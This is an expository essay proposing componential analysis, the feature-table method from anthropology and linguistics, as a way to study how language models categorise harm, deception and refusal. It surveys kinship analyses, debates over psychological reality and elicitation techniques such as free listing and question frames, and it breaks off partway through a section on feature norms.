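# Componential analysis of harm, deception and refusal in language models

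## What componential analysis is and what it could describe in a language model

Componential analysis is a method from linguistics and anthropology that describes a group of related words by the few distinctions that separate them. The usual example is the English words "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". All four apply to human beings, and two distinctions, sex and maturity, are enough to separate each from the others.

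| Word | Male | Mature |
|---|---|---|
| man | + | + |
| woman | − | + |
| boy | + | − |
| girl | − | − |

This table illustrates most of the method's terms. A *domain* is a set of words or cases that belong to one area of meaning, such as people classified by sex and age. A *contrast set* consists of words in a domain that exclude one another at the same level, as "boy" and "girl" do. "Child" belongs to the domain but not to this contrast set, because every boy is also a child. A *semantic feature* is a distinction in meaning that separates some members of a contrast set from others, and a *feature table* gives each word or case its value on every semantic feature. "Human" has no column because it doesn't distinguish any of these words from the others. The anthropologist James Boster explains in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology* that the analyst assigns whatever the words share to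 their common category, then looks for the attributes that distinguish them.

Anthropologists used componential analysis to work out how speakers of unfamiliar languages sort their relatives, plants and colours. Developers train large language models, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to avoid harm, to be honest and to refuse some requests. The method could describe which cases a model groups together as harmful, as deceptive or as requests to refuse, and which distinctions it uses to group them.

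In his encyclopedia entry *Componential Analysis*, Ward Goodenough, one of the method's founders, gives a fuller example than the four-word table. English speakers use "uncle" for a mother's brother, a father's half-brother, a mother's sister's husband and several other relatives. Goodenough replaces this list with five conditions that explain why the word covers them all. An uncle is male, stands two degrees of genealogical distance away, is not in the direct line of descent, belongs to a senior generation, and has no marriage tie to the speaker except in that senior generation. The conditions can be checked by changing one at a time, since each change calls for a different word. A change of sex gives "aunt", a change of distance gives "great-uncle", a change of line gives "grandfather", a change of generation gives "nephew", and a marriage tie outside the senior generation gives "wife's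 uncle". Anyone who doubts a condition can look for a relative who breaks it and is still an uncle.

Goodenough also separates the criteria for applying a word from its associations. "Cloudy" brings chill and rain to mind, but neither is a condition for calling the sky cloudy, and componential analysis deals only with the conditions. This distinction matters for language models because they learn many associations from which words occur together. A strong link between "poison" and "harm" in a model doesn't show which criteria the model uses to classify something as harm.

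### From speech sounds to ethnosemantics

The idea of features comes from the study of speech sounds. In English, "b" and "p" differ mainly in voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, and so do "d" and "t", and "g" and "k". The single feature of voicing therefore covers all three contrasts. The linguists of the Prague School worked on such contrasts in the 1920s and 1930s, and in 1932 one of them, Roman Jakobson, defined the phoneme (a sound that can distinguish one word from another) as a set of simultaneous sound properties. The first feature tables date from 1949, according to Kibort's *Tracking the origins of the concept 'feature'*, when Jakobson published one for Serbo-Croatian and, with John Lotz, one for French. Some cells held a third value, plus-or-minus, because Jakobson's aim of giving every feature two values conflicted with his aim of using few features. Kibort notes that researchers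 now question whether features of sound are innate.

Linguists soon extended features to word meaning, as Kibort (2008) recounts in *A brief history of features*. Goodenough applied the method to the kinship terms of Truk, a group of Pacific islands, in 1951. In 1956 he and the linguist Floyd Lounsbury independently published longer accounts of it at the same time in the journal *Language*, both on kinship. Lounsbury's paper used kinship terms of the Pawnee, a Native American people, which Lewis Henry Morgan had documented in Nebraska in the nineteenth century (American Philosophical Society, *Pawnee materials, Floyd G. Lounsbury Papers*).

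The term has since spread, and Goddard (2009), in *Componential analysis*, applies it in the broadest sense to any attempt to formalize the analysis of word meanings. Goddard counts linguistic anthropology as one of four traditions. It is the most useful here because it included a programme for questioning people whose categories the investigator does not share.

That programme was ethnosemantics, also called ethnoscience, ethnolinguistics and the New Ethnography (Simova, Robertson and Beasley, *Cognitive Anthropology*). Boster traces it to a revolt by graduate students at Yale after the Second World War. They were coding hundreds of societies for George Peter Murdock's cross-cultural comparisons, using ready-made headings to record each society's marriage system and how it built its house walls. They came to feel that the headings did not adequately reflect how members of those societies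 understood themselves, and they wanted methods that would reveal the members' own categories.

Goodenough defined a society's culture as whatever a person has to know or believe to act in ways acceptable to its members. By this standard, a description of a culture is adequate if it lets an outsider pass as a native. Boster compares this test with Turing's test for machine intelligence.

The Trukese word for whale, *raaw*, falls under *iik*, together with most of what English speakers call fish, and Goodenough found no Trukese domain that matches English "animal". An investigator who started with a list of "animals" would have imposed a category that the language lacks. Frake (1962), in *The ethnographic study of cognitive systems*, argued more generally that an investigator's preconceived categories obscure the real content of a culture. He preferred to start from the terms that people readily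 produce, for the practical reason that "with verbal behavior we know how to begin."

Componential analysis was one of several tools. *Ethnographic Semantics* (Colby, Akhmanova and colleagues, 1966) describes another, "programmed specification", in which the investigator uses speakers' own phrases to draw out further statements, to preserve as much of their way of thinking as possible. Critics asked whose way of thinking that was. Simova and colleagues point out that the answer depended on the sex, age and status of the people the anthropologist had interviewed. A similar worry applies to a language model, because its answers can change with the wording of a question, the role it has been told to play and the version of the model.

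### The parts of a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with one token at each position. The model has a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every position, each layer computes a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called an *activation*. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below, at the same position and earlier ones. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token.

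The word "harm" therefore has no single activation. Its activation in "no harm" differs from its activation in "grievous bodily harm" because the preceding text differs. In either phrase, the activation also changes from layer to layer, so a claim about how a model represents harm needs to include the layer and the position in the text.

Researchers often picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the activation. A *direction* is a line in that space along which they think some property varies. If activations for threatening messages tend to lie further along a certain line than activations for friendly ones, that line is a candidate direction for threat. To test whether the model relies on it in producing an answer, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

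Training has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and picks up how they use words. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model using examples of good answers and scores for the answers it produces. Models learn to refuse certain requests mostly in this second stage. A model's use of the word "harm" therefore comes largely from general human writing, while its handling of harmful requests is largely shaped by one company's policy. As a result, the requests it refuses may not match the ones it would call harmful.

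### Word use, treatment of cases, and activations

A componential analysis could map how a model uses words, how it treats cases, or how its activations group those cases. For example, a researcher could study a request for help keeping a surprise party secret from a friend in all three ways. To study word use, the researcher can describe the plan and ask the model whether it counts as deception. To study treatment, the researcher can make the request and see whether the model helps, objects or adds a warning. To study activations, the researcher can record them at the end of the request and check whether they are closer to those for requests about fraud or about gift-wrapping.

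The results could differ. A model might call a plan for a surprise party deceptive, help with it at once, and have activations close to those for ordinary party planning. This need not be inconsistent, since people also agree that a surprise party involves deceiving someone and still help to plan one.

The anthropologist Roger Keesing made a similar point about human beings in 1966. He argued that if every unit of a description must have a name in the language, the result is "an ethnography of how people talk about what they do" and leaves out what they actually do. Berlin, Breedlove and Raven (1968) quote the passage in *Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies*. They doubted that there was as much evidence for this as Keesing believed, and set out to supply some.

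Their evidence came from speakers of Tzeltal, a Maya language of southern Mexico, which has no single word for plants as a whole. The researchers wrote names of plants and animals on slips of paper and asked informants which names went together. The informants easily sorted the plants into one pile and the animals into another. Within the plants, few intermediate groups had names. One informant's class of trees divided directly into 166 kinds, 138 of which had no further subdivisions. Yet informants readily and reliably sorted the names within a class into smaller piles. One unnamed pile of vines held two gourds, two squashes and a pumpkin. Berlin and colleagues point out that these five are also the only members of one botanical tribe that Tzeltal speakers know, so the sorting task is unlikely to have created the grouping.

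A category that speakers name with a word or fixed phrase, such as Tzeltal trees, is a *lexical category*. A *covert category* has no name but shows in how people or models group or treat cases, as with the five vines. Covert categories are likely to be common because naming every combination of features would take too many words. Boster calculates that six yes-or-no features yield 64 combinations, so a language would need 64 words to name them all, but only 12 to name the feature values. Speakers therefore have words only for the combinations they mention constantly. In a model, a covert category might be a set of requests that it declines in the same way but that no English word covers, such as questions about lock-picking, a neighbour's daily routine and the dose at which a sedative becomes dangerous.

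Describing models also requires a term that the fieldwork did not need, *distributed category*, for a category that a model stores in a pattern over many units, contexts or directions rather than in one separable unit. The term describes how the model stores the category, whereas "lexical" and "covert" describe whether the category has a name. A model may store deception in a distributed form even though English has a word for it, and it might store an unnamed category along a single direction.

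### Why harm, deception and refusal are hard cases

Kinship was an easy domain to start with because anthropologists already had a notation for genealogical relations. Goodenough counted it among the few domains for which they could readily collect the data the method required. Extending the method beyond kinship meant inventing new notations, which he called an "arduous but scientifically important task". Harm, deception and refusal are far removed from kinship, and each is hard to analyze for a different reason.

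Harm is a judgement about consequences. It depends on who suffers, how badly, how probably and with what consent, and most of these vary by degrees. Boster describes a similar problem with classifying soil. Soil's texture and colour both vary continuously, and largely independently of each other, so people do not name every combination. The K'ekchi Maya farmers Boster worked with classified soils mainly as "good earth" and "bad earth", according to whether they suited corn. A language model may use "harmful" and "harmless" in much the same way, to divide requests by what to do about them. If so, a table with neat pluses and minuses would describe the model's policy better than it would describe any structure in harm itself.

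Deception depends on belief and intent. If a shop is open, the sentence "the shop is closed" is a lie when the speaker knows it is open, a mistake when the speaker has misread the sign, and neither when an actor says it on stage. The words are the same in all three cases, so a researcher cannot determine the features from the wording alone. With a model, the researcher must first decide what counts as the model believing something. One workable choice is to treat the answer it gives consistently, when nothing in the prompt favours a different one, as its belief. That choice is open to dispute, and so is every plus or minus in the "belief" column that depends on it.

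A model's refusals exist only in its output, so a model serving as the informant also produces the examples under study. In a kinship study, by contrast, the informant's aunts exist whether or not the informant talks about them. Refusal is also hard to separate from harm. Post-training teaches models to refuse requests because they are harmful, and the two tend to occur together in ordinary conversations. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

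Researchers have tried many of the separate steps on language models. They have questioned models about categories and collected their judgements of similarity. They have trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, and used *steering*, changing activations along a direction to see how behaviour changes. They have also trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that express activations as a sum of a few units drawn from a large set, to find candidate distinctions that nobody had named. The full procedure, which is still a proposal, would draw the contrast sets from the model's own answers, fill in a feature table, and test the same table against the model's words, its treatment of new cases and its activations. No published study appears to have done this for harm, deception and refusal.

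## How a table of semantic features is built and tested

In 1960 Anthony Wallace and John Atkins divided componential analysis into five steps, which Boster lists. The analyst records a complete set of kinship terms, or a clearly bounded part of one, and writes down which relatives each term covers. Next the analyst looks for two or more dimensions on which the terms differ, defines each term by its values on those dimensions, and states the structure of the whole set. Checking the table against individual cases then shows whether it works. Several early analysts demonstrated their methods on American English kinship terms, an advantage because any English-speaking reader could dispute the result.

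### Eight kin terms, worked through

Suppose the domain is a speaker's blood relatives one generation up or down. This excludes grandparents, siblings and in-laws, as well as priests called "Father" and family friends called "uncle". English divides the remaining relatives among eight everyday terms. "Parent" and "child" also apply to some of these relatives, but they are more general terms, so they don't belong in this contrast set.

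The next step is to list the relatives each term covers. "Uncle" covers a father's brother and a mother's brother. An aunt's husband is also called an uncle, but he is outside the domain because he is a relative by marriage.

To find the features, the analyst looks for what the relatives under one term have in common, then contrasts them with the relatives under other terms. In *Componential Analysis*, Goodenough calls this contrast the crucial operation. It is needed because a father's brother and a mother's brother have many things in common, most of which have nothing to do with being an uncle. Contrasting uncles with aunts reveals sex as a feature, contrasting them with nephews reveals generation, and contrasting them with fathers reveals line of descent. These three features are enough to distinguish all the terms in the set.

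| Term | Applies to | Male | Senior generation | Direct line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | father | + | + | + |
| mother | mother | − | + | + |
| son | son | + | − | + |
| daughter | daughter | − | − | + |
| uncle | father's or mother's brother | + | + | − |
| aunt | father's or mother's sister | − | + | − |
| nephew | brother's or sister's son | + | − | − |
| niece | brother's or sister's daughter | − | − | − |

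A relative in the direct line is an ancestor or a descendant. Three two-valued features have eight combinations, and English has a term for each.

Deleting a column shows which words that feature distinguishes. Without the sex column, "father" merges with "mother", "son" with "daughter", "uncle" with "aunt" and "nephew" with "niece". English has ordinary words for the first two merged groups, "parent" and "child", but none for the other two. Without the generation column, "father" merges with "son", "mother" with "daughter", "uncle" with "nephew" and "aunt" with "niece".

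If the table leaves out line of descent, it can't distinguish "father" from "uncle", "mother" from "aunt", "son" from "nephew" or "daughter" from "niece". Some languages don't make this distinction. Pukapukan, a Polynesian language, has six kin terms, and generation and gender fully describe them, according to *Logical word learning*. An analyst therefore can't decide whether a feature needs a column without looking at the particular language.

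The last step is to work out each relative's features and check whether the table gives the term that speakers use. A father's sister is female, senior and outside the direct line, so the table correctly classifies her as an aunt. A mother's male cousin is male, senior and outside the direct line, so the table classifies him as an uncle. The standard term is "cousin", although some families do call him an uncle. The table therefore misclassifies him even though it separates all eight terms from one another.

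There are two ways to deal with this. The analyst can narrow the domain until the cousin is no longer in it, which is legitimate but a little too convenient, or can improve the features. Wallace and Atkins's table, which covers fifteen terms, takes the second way by giving line of descent three values:

- *Lineal* relatives are the speaker's ancestors and descendants.
- *Colineal* relatives are outside the direct line, but either all their ancestors are also the speaker's, as with an uncle, or all the speaker's ancestors are also theirs, as with a nephew. Brothers and sisters meet both conditions.
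- *Ablineal* relatives are all the other blood relatives.

A mother's cousin has a parent who is not the speaker's ancestor, and the speaker's father is not the cousin's ancestor. The cousin is therefore ablineal. "Cousin" is the only ablineal term in the table, and it covers both sexes and every generation, so the sex and generation features don't apply to it.

An analyst can more or less guess the features for English. Goodenough had to discover one when he analyzed the kin terms of Moala, an island in Fiji, from another anthropologist's data. Moalans use *tamaqu* for a father and a father's brother, but *vugoqu* for a mother's brother. These terms can't mark which of two intermarrying halves of society a relative belongs to, because Moalan society has no such halves.

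Goodenough drew the chain of relationships that leads to each relative and found that the choice of term depends on whether a certain count is odd or even. He counted the pairs of opposite-sex blood relatives within each generation of the chain except the most junior, then added any marriages in the most junior generation. The count is zero (even) for a father's brother, because the two siblings are the same sex, and one (odd) for a mother's brother, because they differ in sex.

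Two Moalans who have a relative in common can work out a distant relationship without this arithmetic, because an even relative of an even relative, or an odd relative of an odd relative, is even. Together with four simpler features, the odd-even distinction separates all twelve Moalan kin terms.

### Features that cross and features that nest

In the eight-term table, every feature applies to every term, and the columns could stand in any order. Anthropologists call this arrangement a paradigm. Boster's favourite example is Harold Conklin's 1962 analysis of the pronouns of Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines. Three features distinguish its eight pronouns: whether the group includes the speaker, whether it includes the hearer, and whether it is as small as it can be. "I" includes only the speaker. One pronoun means only "you and I", and another means "you and I and others"; English uses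 "we" for both. Each of the eight possible combinations has a pronoun, so Conklin could draw the system as a cube with a pronoun at each corner.

In a tree, by contrast, each feature applies only within one branch, and the order of the features matters. An analyst first separates mammals from fish, then uses one set of features to tell dogs from cats and a different set to tell mackerel from pickerel. The sound of a bark, for example, can't distinguish the two fish because neither barks. Features higher in the tree distinguish more pairs of animals, since whatever separates a dog from a mackerel also separates a cat from a pickerel.

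Boster explains the rarity of paradigms partly by the burden of naming every combination of features. Seven yes-or-no features in a tree separate only eight kinds of thing, so speakers need eight words to name the kinds but fourteen to name the feature values. Speakers refer to one another so often that a full set of pronouns is worth the burden, but few other domains come up as often.

Boster thinks a deeper reason lies in the things themselves. The psychologist Donald Campbell coined "entitivity" for the degree to which a collection counts as a real unit. A family, for example, is more of a unit than the people at a bus stop. Boster adds that people more easily see things as a distinct kind when their features are discrete and depend on one another. Evolution produces such kinds because two species usually come to differ in several ways after they separate, and later splits in each branch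 involve different features. Someone who sees feathers can therefore expect a beak. In a paradigm, people can't predict one feature from another, so they are less likely to see the combinations as kinds of thing.

According to Goodenough, most kinship systems that anthropologists had analyzed by the 1960s were partly paradigms and partly trees. In Moala, for example, generational distance applies to every term, while seniority applies only to some terms for relatives in other generations.

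A model's responses to requests would probably be mixed as well. A request can be harmful or not, and the model can comply or refuse, which gives four combinations. But the feature "gives a reason for refusing" applies only to refusals. An analyst who made it a column for all responses would have to leave the cells for compliant responses blank or, worse, fill them with minuses, which would make compliance look like unexplained refusal.

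### Burling's objection

A table can pass every check and still not contain the distinctions that speakers use. Robbins Burling made this objection in his 1964 paper "Cognition and Componential Analysis: God's Truth or Hocus-Pocus?" Other anthropologists had noticed that a set of terms could have alternative analyses, but as far as Burling knew, nobody had considered how many were logically possible. The method requires only that at least one feature separate each term from every other, and an analyst can usually do this in a great many ways.

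The number of possible analyses grows quickly with the number of terms. Two crossing yes-or-no features can separate four terms in three ways, and three such features can separate eight terms in 840 ways. The eight terms can fill the table's eight rows in 8! = 40,320 orders, but each analysis appears 48 times among them, because the three columns can be arranged in 3! = 6 orders and the pluses and minuses can be swapped in each column (2³ = 8 ways). Allowing trees in which each fork divides a group in two adds another 135,135 analyses.

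Even these figures leave out some complications that Burling raised. Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1964*, a collection of article summaries, mentions two: a word may have more than one meaning, and a table may contain unnecessary features.

One of the 840 tables keeps generation and line of descent but replaces the "male" column with an odder one, which has a plus for senior men and junior women and a minus for senior women and junior men. "Father", "uncle", "daughter" and "niece" therefore get a plus, and "mother", "aunt", "son" and "nephew" get a minus. A relative's generation and value in the new column together determine the relative's sex, so this table assigns the right term exactly as often as the original does. The way people use the eight words therefore can't show which table is in their heads.

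Burling's examples included the names of trees. An analyst might separate evergreens from other trees by their needles, but a cedar's foliage is not clearly needles or leaves. Burling also asked what the "cognitive" difference is between a hemlock and a spruce. He argued that until analysts could answer such questions, a semantic analysis might be little more than "an exercise of the analyst's imagination".

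Burling criticized Frake's study of disease terms among the Subanun of the Philippines on the same grounds. Frake had analyzed only some of the terms, and Burling wanted to see the whole system and know why Frake had chosen that analysis over the hundreds of others that might fit. Burling used two terms from his title, calling an analysis "God's truth" if it describes something that exists in the language and "hocus-pocus" if it is only a set of rules that happens to work. He suspected that most were hocus-pocus and advised his colleagues to settle for showing how words apply to things.

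The journal published replies from Dell Hymes and Frake. Hymes objected that the number of possible analyses matters only if all of them are equally likely. The questions speakers ask show how they sort things, and the features have to fit that sorting, so an analyst does not pick a table at random.

Frake also wanted to work from people's own questions. According to Appell (1973), in *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism*, Frake's method requires an ethnographer to discover how members of a society find things out from one another by collecting the questions they ask and the answers they get. Frake seems to have been less troubled than Burling by the philosophical point. Another anthropologist, Eugene Hammel, attributed to him the suspicion that God's truth *is* hocus-pocus, which would mean that there is nothing to find beyond a set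 of rules that works.

Burling accepted part of Hymes's argument in a reply, but he still asked for a complete analysis of some domain other than kinship or pronouns. He proposed American names for trees because English-speaking readers could judge the result.

Hymes's reply rules out most of the 840 tables. English speakers never ask, for example, whether someone is either a senior man or a junior woman. But it leaves more than one table, because people ask about relatives in different ways, and competent analysts of English kinship kept producing different tables. The reply is also weaker for a language model, which might rely on a distinction that no person would think to ask about.

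Wierzbicka (1987), in *Kinship semantics*, proposed a different limit, which was to define kin terms only with meanings that every language has words for. She argued that this would let analysts find the terms' psychologically real meanings and avoid describing other people's relatives in "ethnographer's English". The limit would rule out many odd features, but analysts would still need evidence that speakers use the ones that remain.

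### Predicting usage and describing how people think

Wallace and Atkins recognized part of this problem in 1960, when they distinguished structural from psychological reality. A table is structurally real if it correctly predicts which term speakers will use, and psychologically real if speakers also rely on its features to choose the term. For the eight terms above, the original table and the one with the strange column are equally real structurally, but at most one of them describes how a given speaker chooses a word on a given occasion. Wallace and Atkins preferred the analysis closest to psychological reality, but Boster points out that they offered no method for identifying it.

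In 1965, Goodenough acted as his own informant and rejected any analysis of English kinship that "just didn't sit right". His judgment had some basis, since he was a native speaker and knew the alternatives. But two native speakers can disagree about what sits right, and the method provides no way to settle the disagreement.

Wallace concluded in the same year that the evidence had to come from outside componential analysis. According to Appell, Wallace wanted techniques for identifying the dimensions that speakers really use, and for showing that speakers do *not* use a dimension the analyst has come up with. Analysts tend to neglect the second task because they rarely have reason to doubt a feature that fits the data.

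By 1967 Goodenough held that there is no single true view for the anthropologist to find. People can use a kin term in the same way but have somewhat different ideas of what it signifies, and one person may have more than one idea. He therefore considered any table adequate if it leads an outsider to use the terms as native speakers do. He compared such a table to a grammar, which describes how people speak, not how they think about speaking.

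Goodenough's standard is sufficient for a researcher who only wants to predict whether a model will call a certain sort of plan deceptive, because any table that predicts this reliably will do. But changing the model's behaviour by altering its activations requires knowing which distinctions the model computes, and a table can predict every answer without identifying them.

### Testing two kinship tables against each other

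In 1964, A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade found a way to compare tables. They used the same English kin terms as Wallace and Atkins, but described each relative as a path from the speaker. In their notation, a mother's brother's son is *a+f0m−m*. The path starts from a person of either sex (*a*), goes up to a female parent (*+f*), across to her brother (*0m*) and down to his son (*−m*). They then used rules for combining similar paths to reduce the relatives under each term to a single expression.

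Their table differed from the earlier one in two ways. It had two values for line of descent instead of three, which put brothers and sisters with parents and children among the direct relatives. Wallace and Atkins had grouped them with uncles and aunts. It also gave the same generational distance to reciprocal terms, which are the terms two relatives use for each other, such as "grandfather" and "grandson". The three terms below show the difference.

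| Term | Wallace and Atkins | Romney and D'Andrade |
|---|---|---|
| grandfather | lineal, two generations up | direct, two generations away, senior |
| father | lineal, one generation up | direct, one generation away, senior |
| grandson | lineal, two generations down | direct, two generations away, junior |

In Wallace and Atkins's table, a grandfather is one generation from a father and four from a grandson, so "grandfather" should seem more similar to "father" than to "grandson". Romney and D'Andrade instead expected people to find "grandfather" and "grandson" more alike, because the two terms are reciprocal.

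One test used 116 high school students and eight terms for male relatives. The students saw all 56 possible groups of three terms and said which term in each group differed most from the other two. If most students set "father" apart from "grandfather" and "grandson", for instance, they are treating the other two as more alike.

The students judged reciprocal terms more similar than terms that were closer in absolute generation, as Romney and D'Andrade had expected. The researchers also used multidimensional scaling, which places items in a space so that similar ones lie close together. The three dimensions it produced matched reciprocity, generational distance and line of descent, the features of their own table. They concluded that their table had greater psychological validity than its rival.

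Boster thinks that this conclusion "hangs on a fairly slender thread." When the three terms are "grandfather", "father" and "grandson", most American English speakers pick "father" as the odd one out. When they are "my grandfather", "my father" and "my grandson", most pick "my grandson", as Wallace and Atkins's table predicts. The word "my" makes people think of particular individuals, and two mature men seem more alike than a man and a boy. Both tables may describe ways that speakers can compare the terms, and the wording determines which one they use.

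All eight terms were for men, so the test also could not show how much sex matters to people's judgements. Its results depended on how much weight each feature carries, because a list of features doesn't determine how similar two things should seem without a rule for combining them. If every difference in the table above counts equally, Romney and D'Andrade's features put "grandfather" as far from "father" as from "grandson", with one difference in each case.

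Later work supports the general approach. Widmer, Romney and Boyd (1999) asked college students to judge how similar terms were, including terms for step-relatives. The distinction between blood relatives and step-relatives was crucial, and the pattern of judgements matched the predictions from componential analysis.

Boster thinks the study's most important contribution was to analyze relatives as paths, because a kin term names a relationship between people, not a kind of person. Romney and D'Andrade also built their table from one kind of data and tested it with another. Boster considers this an important step forward at the time, but it had little lasting effect on the field. Anthropologists liked the similarity judgements so much that they began to build their models directly from them and abandoned componential analysis. They thereby lost the independent test, since a model built from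 people's judgements will agree with those judgements.

A table must therefore predict data that the analyst did not use to build it. New cases are an obvious first test. In 1956 Goodenough observed that speakers can use a word in new contexts and still be understood, and he required an analysis to let the analyst do the same. The eight-term table failed this test when applied to the mother's cousin.

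However, new cases cannot distinguish between tables that always assign the same terms, so the analyst needs a different kind of data, such as judgements of similarity. In the original eight-term table, "father" and "son" differ on one feature, and "father" and "daughter" differ on two. The table with the strange column reverses these counts. If all features count equally, people's answers to whether a father is more like a son or a daughter would support one table over the other.

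To apply this standard to a language model, a researcher might build a table of semantic features for deception from the model's labels for a hundred statements. The researcher would finalize the table before collecting more data, then use it to predict how the model will label new statements and which statements it will judge to be alike.

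## How to elicit a model's categories by questioning it

Anthropologists question people to build a feature table and to collect the similarity judgements that test it. A researcher can ask a language model much the same questions.

| Technique | Example of a question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free listing | "List all the kinds of dishonesty you can think of." | Ordered lists of words |
| Question frame | "Is a bluff a kind of lie?" | Yes or no for each pair of words |
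| Feature listing or rating | "What is true of a bluff?" or "How harmful is a bluff, from 1 to 9?" | A set of features, or a number for each word |
| Pile sorting | "Put the words that belong together into groups." | Groups of words |
| Triad test | "Which differs most from the others: lie, bluff or withhold?" | One odd word out of every three |

A model's answers, like a person's, can depend on the wording of a question and the order of the items. They also depend on the *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. The program raises every token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" has 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 to about 0.67 and 0.33. At a temperature of 0, the program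 always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time.

### Free listing

In a free-listing task, informants name everything they can think of in a category, such as contagious diseases. Gatewood, in *Culture… One Step at a Time*, recommends it for exploring people's vocabulary because it doesn't impose the investigator's categories on them. The results also seem repeatable. Wagner, in *Free Listing Is a Reliable Method for Elucidating the Conceptual Structure*, collected five sets of lists about music and found the same leading terms in all of them. But the lists are rarely complete. Brewer (2002), in *Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks*, says that people often omit items they know because they forget them or don't realize that they should list everything.

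The usual measure of an item's prominence is Smith's salience index, or Smith's *S*. An item in position *k* on a list of *n* items scores (*n* + 1 − *k*)/*n*, and a list that omits the item scores 0. The index is the average score over all *N* lists:

*S* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*n* + 1 − *k*)/*n*

*AnthroTools* (Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane, 2017) gives the example of people listing what the word "dog" brings to mind. "Labrador" in third place on a list of 20 scores 18/20, or 0.9, and "purple" in last place scores 0.05. If only one person in ten mentions "purple", its *S* is 0.005.

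The index combines how many lists include an item with how early the item appears in them. *Two Indices Are Better than One* (Bimler and Uusküla, 2021) distinguishes the two. On ten-item lists, a word that comes first in half the lists and is missing from the rest has an *S* of 0.5, and so does a word that comes sixth in all of them. A researcher should therefore report both measures, to distinguish a form of deception that a model names first under one wording but omits under another from one that it names later in the list under every wording.

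Counting the items is hard because the total depends on which answers are treated as the same. In Gatewood's example, four people each list five "kinds of American cars". One names companies, two name models and one names body types such as "sedan". Counted exactly as written, the lists contain 20 different items. Treating "Taurus" and "Ford Taurus" as the same item, and doing the same for two other models, leaves 17. Merging each model with its company leaves 10.

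People run out of items when listing, and Gatewood finds that 90 seconds is enough for American college students in many domains. A model instead tends to list as many items as the prompt requests, so the later ones may be padding.

In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) adapted free listing to groups of models. They asked nine models from several developers for 25 ranked answers to each question and told them to write "N/A" if they ran out. The questions came from Infinity-Chat 100, a collection of 100 real requests that other researchers had used to show that models give similar answers, and from a set of 27 questions of their own on subjects such as human distress and how models describe themselves. For Infinity-Chat 100, they used two versions of the instructions and up to three temperatures, and ran each combination five times, for up to 30 lists per model for each request.

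Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the items from the lists. A program then grouped items with similar meanings, and the researchers calculated Smith's *S* for each group. This solves the problem of the American cars by having the program determine which items count as the same. In a study of deception, the program would group or separate "fib" and "white lie" before the analyst had seen either.

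For 93 of the 100 requests, the models' ranked lists overlapped more than expected by chance. The overlap was about 6.5 times the chance level for the 24 "narrowest" requests, such as paraphrasing a sentence, but only 1.09 times for the 13 "widest", such as naming a meaning of life. Part of this contrast results from Wigler and Tsfasman's formula for width, which counts high overlap as a sign of narrowness.

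The shared answers were often only the models' defaults. When the instructions told the models to push beyond their first instincts, more than half of their ideas for 65 of the 100 requests were missing from the lists they gave under plainer instructions. So a model's first list, like a person's, is incomplete.

Prompt wording had a large effect on models' answers to questions about their own processing. When one question supplied terms such as "noticing", "effort" and "surprise", 78.3% of the ideas in the answers were close in meaning to words in the question, and the overlap between models was only 1.10 times the chance level. Without those terms, that share fell to 4.4% and the overlap rose to 2.27 times chance. Removing suggestive words doesn't always increase overlap. When Wigler and Tsfasman removed them from six of the Infinity-Chat requests, echoing of the prompt fell for all six,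 but overlap between models fell for three and rose for three. If a prompt asks for "forms of dishonesty, such as lying and misleading", models could repeat those examples, so it is safer to give none.

The models also differed from one another in consistent ways. Wigler and Tsfasman gave each model five long personality profiles to adopt, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the answers which model had produced them. It was right 87.7% of the time, against about 11% for guessing among the nine models. It identified the profile only 32.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing, even when it compared answers from a single model. One model's list of the kinds of deception is therefore poor evidence about models in general, even if the researcher has asked it to adopt many different personalities.

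One of the 27 questions, on a subject close to refusal, asks how an AI system should decide when to withhold something a user has explicitly requested. The answers would show a model's stated principles, which may not match what it declines in practice.

### Question frames

A free list doesn't show how its items are related. "Deception", "lie" and "fib" might appear together, although a fib is a kind of lie and a lie is a kind of deception. To find these relations, the researcher uses a question frame, which is a sentence with blanks such as "Is a ___ a kind of ___?", and fills it with every pair of words. Words that are kinds of the same thing but not of each other are candidates for a contrast set. The researcher still has to ask whether one act can be both, because "lie" and "bluff" might overlap even if neither is a kind of the other.

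The questioner should also ask each question in reverse. If a model agrees that a bluff is a kind of lie and that a lie is a kind of bluff, it either treats the words as synonyms or tends to say yes. English speakers also use "kind of" as a hedge, so the questioner should also try a stricter wording, such as "Is every bluff a lie?", which might get a different answer.

A researcher can ask a model about each pair in a new conversation, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones, as they can with a person. A single yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the decision was. At a temperature of 0, a model answers "yes" whether it gives that answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. If the developer provides the probabilities, the researcher can read them directly. Otherwise, the researcher can set the temperature to 1 and count the answers over many runs.

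### Listing and rating features

One can fill in a feature table directly by asking a model questions of the form "Is it true that a ___ has ___?" Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues used this approach in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* to build NOVA, a very large table of everyday objects. Fifty people listed features of 786 things, such as "has stripes" for a tiger. The researchers merged features with nearly the same meaning, then kept a random sample of about 8,200.

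People asked to list a thing's features mention only a fraction of what they know. Most mention a long neck for giraffes and swans, but when asked, they agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have one too. A blank cell in a table made from these lists therefore doesn't mean that the feature is absent. Checking every cell would take about 6.4 million questions, so Suresh and colleagues used models to answer them.

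First they tested eight models against human answers. At least five people judged each of about 10,500 pairs of an object and a feature, and the researchers kept the 6,122 pairs on which everyone agreed. They scored the models with *d*′, a measure that a model can't improve just by answering "true" more often:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

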